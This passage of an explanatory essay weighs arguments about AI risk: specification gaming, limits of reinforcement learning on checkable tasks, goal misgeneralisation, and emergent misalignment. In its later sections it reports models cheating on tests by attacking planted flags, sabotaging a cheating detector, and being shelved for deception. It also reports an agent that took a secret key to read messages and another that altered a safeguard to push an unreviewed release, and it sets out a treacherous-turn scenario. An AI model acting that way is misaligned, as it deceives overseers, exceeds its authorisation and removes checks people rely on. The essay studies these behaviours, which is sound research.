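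Whether an agent has reason to seek power depends heavily on the drawbacks of gaining it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, writes that taking over the universe would help her find romance if she could do it for free, but that it is so expensive and difficult that the idea is laughable. An intelligence explosion might make power much easier to gain for whichever system came out ahead, so instrumental convergence is more worrying if one happens. But Gallow warns against assuming that the drawbacks would be small. A drawback is something the agent does not want, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, we cannot work out what that is by reasoning alone.

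### Variables left out of the objective

Russell (2014) described a more general hazard in *Of myths and moonshine*. A system that sets n variables, but whose objective depends on only k of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Samuel had said that a machine is not a genie because it has no will, but the hazard Russell described does not require a will, because it comes from the system pursuing its objective literally.

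Imagine a machine running a paper mill beside a river. It can treat any share of the waste water, t, from 0 to 100%, but treatment takes power away from the production line. The mill's daily output in tonnes is

w = 100 − 0.2t

The owner would accept 80 tonnes to keep the river clean, but tells the machine only to maximise output. Each percentage point of water treated lowers output by 0.2 tonnes, so the machine treats none and makes 100 tonnes. A machine that was worse at maximising output would do less damage. One that tried three settings at random and kept the most productive would treat 25% of the water on average, and one that tried ten would treat about 9%.

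Suppose the owner now deducts c tonnes from the score for every percentage point left untreated:

score = 100 − 0.2t − c(100 − t)

If c is 0.3, treating another point saves more than it costs, so the machine treats everything. If c is 0.1, half the weight needed, the machine still treats nothing, and the river is as dirty as it was when the owner left it out of the goal.

Russell was right to write "often", because an instruction that leaves something out does not always harm it. If the mill could sell what it filtered out of the water, the same careless instruction might clean the river by accident.

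It might seem safer to ask for less. If the target is 75 tonnes, the machine can treat all the water and run the line a little below full speed. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers this objection and finds a problem with it. Suppose the machine's score is −(w − 75)², which is highest when output is exactly on target. Because breakdowns make output vary, the machine maximises

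expected score = −(variance of w) − (average w − 75)²

With full treatment, the line has only 5 tonnes of spare capacity for catching up after a breakdown. Say its output averages 75 tonnes with a standard deviation of 5, giving an expected score of −25. Without treatment, it has 25 tonnes of spare capacity and might average 75 tonnes with a standard deviation of 1, giving −1. That score is higher, so the machine again stops treating the water.

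Accepting any output between 65 and 85 tonnes might not help. If breakdowns took output outside that range one day in 20, a strict maximiser would still pollute the river to keep output within the range on that day too. The owner needs either to specify how much a small gain in certainty is worth or to use a machine that maximises less strictly.

In all these examples, someone writes down the objective and leaves something out. Grace doubts that modern systems fail this way. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an AI trained on photographs of faces almost never does. She thinks a system that learned human values from many examples might similarly get them slightly wrong without missing any of them entirely.

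*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* takes up a related objection from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. He argues that a machine literal enough to answer a request for human happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip would have misunderstood much simpler requests long before. Thorstad tested this on one of Russell's scenarios, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. He asked GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

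These replies make crude misunderstandings look unlikely in a capable system. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do, and a system can understand what people want without wanting it. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* therefore separates the claim that an indifferent AI could harm people, which it presents as one most readers would accept, from the more disputed claim that it is hard to make an AI care about them.

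Russell would rather not rely on a complete specification. He proposes machines that aim to serve human values, are unsure what those values are, and learn about them from people's choices. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot first lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner does so only when the plan is bad, the average is 6. The robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone. It would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain the plan was good, and it would gain less if the owner often misjudged plans.

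### Docile machines and single-minded ones

In a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain how to make it docile. The condition is also slightly circular, because people would need a reason to trust the machine before they could trust its advice on controlling it. They might avoid this problem if the advice was much easier to check than to think of.

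Grace questions whether useful machines have to be dangerous maximisers. A perfect maximiser would always choose whatever scored highest on a single measure, which takes more computing than any real system could do. Real systems fall somewhere between a thermostat and a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68°F. Grace thinks many systems may be useful without being nearly that extreme. Such a system could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules for different situations, without looking for new ways to make houses tidier.

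Grace also argues that if a strict maximiser does serious harm whenever its goal is slightly wrong, it will often annoy its owner long before it threatens the world. Employers similarly tend to prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success by unexpected means. But buyers have less reason to worry about harm to others than to themselves, so she expects them to choose more single-minded systems than would be best for society.

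In one scenario from 2022, Grace imagined that most demand would be for systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, rather than systems that pursue goals. Companies have since put AI agents to work on long tasks, so that scenario looks less likely. Her broader doubt still stands, because an agent can finish a week of programming without wanting to control everything that might affect the work. It may also care only about the near future. For example, someone trying to win a timed chess game has no time to get rich and buy better chess lessons.

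Grace concludes that catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern, but she cannot see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely. She notes that the same argument would seem to show that large corporations will destroy humanity. They pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual, but people have more or less managed to live with them so far.

### Pace and goals together

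How fast AI improves and whether it has the goals people intended are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| Pace and goals | What people could forecast | What people could correct, and when | Who expects or warns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion, intended goals | The broad result, but few of the methods | The aim itself, before the explosion, and later only if the machine accepts changes | Kurzweil; Good, if the machine is docile |
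| Explosion, unintended goals | Perhaps some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources | The goal, before the explosion, and possibly nothing afterwards | Yudkowsky; Bostrom |
| Gradual progress, intended goals | The broad result, and abilities a year or so ahead | Mistakes, as each new system reveals them | LeCun; Domingos |
| Gradual progress, unintended goals | Abilities a year or so ahead, and harms that resemble earlier ones | Visible harms, after they begin and if someone is willing to act | Wiener; Russell, on social media; Grace, as a possibility |

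The authors differ in how confident they are. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2023 that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone dies. Bostrom hedges much more. Russell's worry about wrong objectives applies whether AI improves quickly or slowly. Thorstad doubts there will be an intelligence explosion. He expects AI goals to be somewhat wrong but has seen no good argument that they will be catastrophically wrong.

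The table's forecasts for intended goals depend on knowing what the machine is trying to achieve. For unintended goals, Bostrom suggested asking which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal, but Thorstad's and Gallow's objections make those predictions less reliable than he thought. He also suggested that a system copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them.

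An explosion could also make unintended goals more likely. An AI might become superhuman before people have finished teaching it their values, which *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* compares to a toddler suddenly becoming a genius. Gradual progress would leave more time for teaching, and Grace expects it would also give people long experience of dealing with systems that grab for power.

That experience would be less useful if systems with the wrong goals behaved well until they no longer had to. Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates with people while this helps it calculate digits of pi, and turns on them as soon as it expects to get more digits without them. If a system knew that people would correct its goals once they discovered them, it would have a reason to act as though it shared their goals. Slower progress would then help mainly by giving researchers time to learn how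 to check a system's goals directly.

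## Whether abilities stay within what the training signal rewards

The claim that an AI system gains only the abilities its training signal rewards is easier to test than the claim about its goals, because researchers can measure its abilities before and after training. Recent progress seems at first to support the claim about abilities, since AI has improved fastest at verifiable tasks, where a computer can reward right answers directly.

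*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists some expensive feats that AI systems had achieved by 2026. They proved a result about the equations of fluid flow, found faster ways to multiply matrices, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. In all these cases, a computer can do most of the checking. A proof checker can verify the proof, tests show whether the translated program works, and an attack on Linux either succeeds or fails. One clear exception on the list is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, because someone still has to test whether the drugs work.

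### Why checking matters

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, attributes this pattern to what he calls "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku that takes an hour to solve and a minute to check. Others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

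He calls a task "easy to check" when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. Training uses the result of each check to adjust the model, so a task with fast and reliable checks gives the model far more to learn from. People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or tests.

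Wei's evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks lacking most of the properties that make a task easy to check would struggle to become popular. If so, we would see the same pattern even if AI were improving just as quickly at tasks that are hard to check. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a fairer test because she chose both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. AI did better than she expected at proofs and worse at organising a birthday party, which fits the same pattern.

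### Learning from checkable answers

Researchers call the training method behind much of this progress reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, it works like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it, say eight. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward, r, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
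3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group:

   A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

4. Training adjusts the parameters so that attempts with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.
5. The process repeats with other problems, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its A is 2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem or grades the steps. An attempt that includes two wrong approaches before reaching the right answer gets the same reward as one that goes straight to it.

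If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens with the problems a model would have to learn from to exceed its present abilities. It is therefore unclear whether the method can teach a model anything it could not already do occasionally.

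### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

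1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So if training only makes existing successes more frequent, pass@1 should rise a lot and pass@256 should hardly change. If training adds new abilities, both should rise.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, before and after 450 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

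| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Similar, but not used in training | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| From an easier test | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to be right on its first attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 given enough attempts. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original model had also solved. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures.

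To check whether the original model was just guessing lucky answers over 256 attempts, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the school-level problems it found hardest, those it got right less than 5% of the time. It had solved 25 of them, and for 24 it had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Luck is even less plausible in programming, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. They found that training on worked solutions from a stronger model can take a model past that limit.

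### Longer training

The main challenge to this conclusion came from ProRL, a 2025 paper that argued earlier experiments had stopped too soon. It reported that a small model trained for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles found solutions the original model could not.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models on 3,404 questions. For most questions, the models had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that the original model never did, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, so training does seem to have narrowed the range of questions the model could solve. Some of the gains seem real too, because on three kinds of puzzle an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the original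 however many attempts both had. But the largest improvements were in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 attempts.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that both sides are right about different stages of training. Early on, training makes a model's most likely answers even more likely and rarer ones less likely, including some good ones. Once the common answers are nearly certain, training can barely raise their probability further, so an occasional success with a better but rarer answer starts to make that answer more likely. This is mathematically plausible, but Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order on two tests, where the number of problems a model could solve had risen midway through training but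 fell below its starting level by the end.

The number of attempts per problem during training also affects whether a model keeps improving. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and got it improving again by increasing the attempts per problem from 16 to 512. If a model finds a solution once in 500 attempts, the chance of finding it at least once is 3% with 16 attempts and 64% with 512. Some of the apparent limit therefore comes from how much computing power people are willing to use.

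### Experiments in 2026

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspected that the narrowing came from the fine-tuning on worked solutions that developers usually do before reinforcement learning. They built a small model from scratch and tried skipping that step. Reinforcement learning then raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, even for versions of the model trained on very little text. One such version's pass@1 rose from about 2% to 18%. Pass@32 fell only when the model had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same problems.

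However, 32 attempts are too few to show that the model gained new abilities. If training raised the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 5% per attempt, pass@32 would rise from 28% to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training. Yue and colleagues had also skipped fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing at 256 attempts, so fine-tuning cannot fully explain it.

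Cai and colleagues came closer to repeating the original test. They trained five models and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then tried three rounds in which they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions, and only then began reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. A few worked examples made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, and reinforcement learning could then build on that.

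Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows the same thing in a setting simple enough to control completely. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, and they learned each almost perfectly. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 40721 becomes 07214. The other adds three to the first digit, so 40721 becomes 70721. Qu then tried to teach the models, using reinforcement learning, to do two to four operations in a row, mixing the two kinds. Some versions had first seen 100 or 300 worked examples of such combinations. The table shows their success on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

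| Worked examples of combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Without examples, two of the models learned nothing, even though they could do every step separately. They never completed a whole combination of steps, so they were never rewarded. Qu found that Gemma did learn because, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave it enough successes to learn from.

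Reinforcement learning can make a model better at combining skills once it can combine them at all. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that had not seen any did not improve. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised one model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that did well on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and scored near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

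The evidence so far favours Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning mostly makes models reliable at things they could already do occasionally, and it extends their abilities when it has some success to start from. These experiments used models far smaller than the best ones, so they don't show how far the same method would go with a leading company's model and budget.

### Reliability over many steps

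The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will produce the whole proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises its chance at each step to 99%, it will succeed on more than a third of attempts. The model can now produce a proof that was previously out of reach, even though it has learned no new kind of step. Real tasks are more forgiving, because a system can notice a mistake and go back, but the effect is the same.

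Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. In the strictest sense, then, the model could already produce any proof before training, but so could random typing. A more useful test is whether anyone could get the proof from the model in a realistic number of attempts.

### Abilities from predicting text

Qwen2.5-7B could solve two thirds of the training problems within 256 attempts before Yue and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning. It had gained most of that ability by predicting text. Its developers included mathematics in that text, but the prediction error didn't measure whether the model could solve problems. The finding that reinforcement learning adds few abilities may therefore give the specification argument less support than it seems to.

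Models have learned to translate and write code because these abilities help them predict text. Some web pages give the same passage in English and French, and a model that can translate will predict the second version better. Code often comes with a description of what it does, so turning descriptions into code helps a model predict the code.

Language models also learn to pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt. If a page lists "bread, pain; milk, lait; cheese", the next word is probably "fromage", and a model can work that out from the pattern. Text is full of patterns that writers invent as they go along, so being good at spotting them helps a model predict the next word. A user can later show the model how her office labels its files, and it may label the next one correctly. Its parameters do not change in the process, and no training signal rewarded it for using her office's system.

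Predicting text can even reward abilities that the writers lacked. A sudoku book prints the puzzles at the front and the solutions at the back. The book's maker could create the puzzles by removing numbers from completed grids, but a model has to solve them to predict the solutions accurately. The model may never learn to do this, but it would get a better score if it did.

People still influence which abilities appear by choosing the training text. Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion word fragments of mostly mathematical text to the 50 billion their model had been trained on, and reinforcement learning then improved it much more on hard problems. Making the model four times larger instead did not do this. Choosing the text makes some abilities more likely, but it does not let developers list what the model will learn.

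The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes useful patterns of reasoning as arising spontaneously during reinforcement learning, without anyone programming them. Yue and colleagues found that models sometimes reflected on their mistakes even before this training, so it may only have made reflection more common, though on either account nobody specified the behavior.

### Work that a computer cannot check

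There is little sign so far that practice in mathematics makes a model better at everything. If it did, the limits of automatic checking would matter much less. Bansal and colleagues tested their models on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning left the scores essentially unchanged, and fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points. The gains that Yue and colleagues measured did carry over to a different mathematics test, where the success rate on a single attempt more than doubled.

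This is the best evidence for the claim about abilities, since the models improved at the kind of task that earned rewards and at little else. But it comes from a small model practising fairly simple mathematics. The six benchmarks also have answers a computer can mark, so they don't measure whether the model got better at giving advice or planning a wedding. Testing that would require human judges, who are slow and often disagree. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checks a bottleneck for reinforcement learning, and the same bottleneck makes it hard to measure how far the gains spread. Chan and colleagues think the key question in judging whether a shortage of data will slow AI down is how widely this kind of training generalises.

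### A proof that people had not found

Automatic checking does not restrict AI to things people already know how to do. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the fluid-flow result on Genewein and colleagues' list, is a good example. It concerns this equation:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν measures how thick it is, and f is an outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever or could reach infinite speed in finite time (a mathematical singularity). OpenAI's agents proved that such a singularity can form under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof.

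People supplied the question and required every step of a proof to follow from accepted ones, but they did not supply the method. They did not even have to say which answer they wanted, because a proof in either direction would have settled the question. A proof checker can reward work that no person could have done, whereas a teacher who marks everything personally may not recognise an answer better than her own.

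The AI's share of the credit for the discovery is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed more than the question, although nobody had published a proof.

### Narrow and broad objectives

If an AI's abilities stay within what its training signal rewards, how limited they are depends on how broad its objective is. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it has worked on is, roughly, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. If that were a system's only objective, it might become extraordinarily good at packing hexagons, but nobody would expect it to learn to write persuasive letters.

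Training a system to predict human text rewards learning how to persuade, because people write persuasive letters. People also write computer viruses, chemistry textbooks and scams, and anything the system learns that helps it predict these lowers its error. So even if a system learns only what this objective rewards, that rules out very few abilities.

Success at research is a similarly broad objective. A system rewarded for improving AI models could benefit from learning to program, design experiments and interpret the results. It might also benefit from learning to persuade colleagues to give it more computing time, or to exploit a weakness in the test used to score it. Its developers would have written one short objective without choosing any of these abilities, and they would have even less say in what it learned if the system also set its own exercises.

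Current models are trained with both kinds of objective. They first learn a wide range of abilities from text, many of them unreliable, and reinforcement learning then improves the reliability of those whose results can be checked. The other abilities may remain. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries five times will probably see only failures and may conclude that it lacks the ability, but someone who tries 256 times will probably succeed at least once.

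Even testing each skill separately can miss skills a model has. Qu trained some models on only one of the two operations and then showed them 300 examples of combinations. When Qu asked for the second operation alone, the models almost always failed, yet they sometimes used it correctly in the middle of a longer problem. After reinforcement learning, they solved 17% to 40% of the combinations on a single attempt.

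## Whether trained systems pursue the goals they were given

The specification argument also claims that a trained system pursues only the goals its developers gave it. But developers may write down a goal that differs from the one they intended, and training may produce a system whose goal differs from the one they wrote down.

Both failures are hard to spot, because researchers have to infer a modern AI system's goal from what it does. They learn little from ordinary use, since a system with a slightly wrong goal usually behaves just like one with the right goal. Most of the useful experiments therefore put a system in situations where the two goals would lead to different actions.

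### Scoring without succeeding

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring, as the girl did when she chose the thinnest books. Developers can make it more likely by leaving something they care about out of the objective, as in Russell's examples, or by checking for success carelessly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, documents a clear case from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity practice problems. In each problem, a model has to break into a particular target and bring back a flag, a piece of text that proves it got in. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted another flag in the software that ran the test. Reaching that flag took about as much effort as solving one of the easier problems, but it was not part of the assignment.

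In OpenAI's test, a planted flag marked success, but OpenAI wanted the model to solve the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the flag in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning effort. OpenAI had deliberately picked problems on which honest attempts would nearly always fail, and it ran the test without its usual safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often Sol cheats in normal use. OpenAI developed the test after the Hugging Face incident. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in that incident were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests but acted together outside their assignment and broke into another company's systems.

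Training could teach a model to cheat. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a very hard problem. Seven find nothing, and one returns a flag from the wrong place. If the checking program looks only at the flag, that attempt gets the same reward as an honest solution, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

When a problem is harder, cheats tend to make up a larger share of the attempts that training rewards, because honest work succeeds less often. Suppose a model cheats in one attempt in ten, and cheating works half the time while honest work succeeds 1% of the time. Then about 85% of the rewarded attempts are cheats.

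Sol had finished training before this test, so it got no reward for cheating. It had presumably learned to cheat on earlier tasks that rewarded shortcuts. LeCun said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were doing what people had asked, and one could say the same of Sol if people had asked it only for a flag. But OpenAI holds that a well-aligned model should know that some actions are inappropriate even when nobody has blocked them and they would help with the task. Nobody could list all such actions in advance, so OpenAI's written goal will always leave out part of what it intends.

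GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted flag, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI had not trained it on planted flags, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Encouragingly, that training seems to have carried over to a new kind of opportunity to cheat. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult problems.

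### An agent that ran past the coin

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the scoring is right. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

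Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

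*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, writes the two goals as two rewards:

R = 1 when the agent first reaches the coin, and 0 otherwise

R′ = 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise

When the coin is always at the right-hand end, R and R′ are equal on every level. Training based only on the scores therefore cannot distinguish an agent that pursues coins from one that pursues going right, however long it runs. The researchers trained a *CoinRun* agent on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, but nothing in that training favored pursuing the coin over going right.

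When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Any agent that heads right will run into many coins by accident, and the trained agent's small lead could come from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Without the baseline, a reader might have concluded from the 59% that the agent usually wanted the coin.

More varied training can solve the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, got the same result, and then placed the training coins at random within the rightmost fifth of each level. An agent trained this way went for the coin wherever it was. A little variety helps because pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the agent's score, which lets training distinguish between the two goals. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 20, and running right misses it half the time, an agent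 that only runs right scores 97.5% instead of 100%.

The experimenters could fix the agent because they knew which goals it might be confusing. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It generally chose the gem. This was a mistake only if its makers cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in the training had specified which mattered. A real-world goal, such as giving honest advice, differs from similar goals in far more ways than finding a yellow line does, and nobody has a complete list of those differences.

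People scored the CoinRun agent on reaching coins, but it learned to do something else. The agent may have no goal at all, only a habit of running right, but the specification argument applies either way. The experiment cannot show how often such mismatches occur in large language models, which train on much more varied material.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Language models can learn behavior that their training examples don't appear to contain. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained finished models on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave people.

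The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese model for programming. On selected open-ended questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers (ones at odds with what its makers wanted) about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment because it appears without anyone training for it.

Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so the extra training alone did not cause it. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not have it either. That code was much the same as in the original experiment, but the model was now helping a student rather than putting an unsuspecting person at risk. A plausible explanation is that the model in the original experiment learned something about the sort of character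 who would write such an answer, and then answered other questions in that character.

This result counts against the view that a training signal teaches only what it scores. The signal here scored how well the model reproduced certain pieces of code, and did not score its views on whether AI should rule people. But Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples on purpose, so their experiment leaves open whether a company could produce the same effect by accident.

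Anthropic researchers examined that question in a study published in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that the tests counted it as a pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to this kind of cheating. As the model learned to cheat, which the researchers expected, it also became more willing to deceive people and to cooperate with users who had malicious aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code from a safety research project, in 12% of attempts it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

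The link is less artificial than in Betley's experiment, since the tasks came from real training and the model found the reward by itself. But the result can't be used to estimate how often released models behave like this, because the researchers had told the model about the cheats and picked tasks vulnerable to them.

They also found that preventing the cheating reduced the damage, as did making the model's safety training more varied. Most surprisingly, it also helped to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. This fits the result with the educational code, because in both cases the model did much the same thing but had less reason to connect it with being harmful or dishonest.

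Standard safety training on ordinary conversations was less successful, because the model then behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when working on longer tasks by itself. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which can reappear when something in the context triggers it. Telling a model that cheating is acceptable could have the same weakness. The model might associate bad behaviour with that instruction and behave well in a test only because the test omits it.

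### What the 2026 models did

Companies now run many tests for misalignment before they release a model. The table gives some of OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
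| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took a seriously objectionable action in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed the tests in the first four rows to provoke bad behaviour, so those rates are much higher than anyone should expect in normal use. The test in the last row is closer to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, replayed each one up to the final step, and had both models continue from there with simulated tools. A monitoring system flagged 73 of Sol's tasks and 34 of Astra's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

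In one of the flagged tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages without asking. In another, a user asked it to release emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the release, so Astra altered the safeguard and tried again.

Astra was trying to do what the user had asked in both cases. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to a mixture of overeagerness and treating anything not clearly forbidden as permitted, and has not seen Astra take a harmful action as part of a larger plan of its own. The claim that AI systems pursue the tasks people give them therefore holds up fairly well here, but it is much less reassuring than Domingos suggested. A user who wants duplicate notifications to stop also wants the model to leave other people's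 messages alone, but would not normally think to say so.

According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had not wanted a deceptive model, and its previous model had deceived people less than the one before it, but that improvement did not carry over to Astra.

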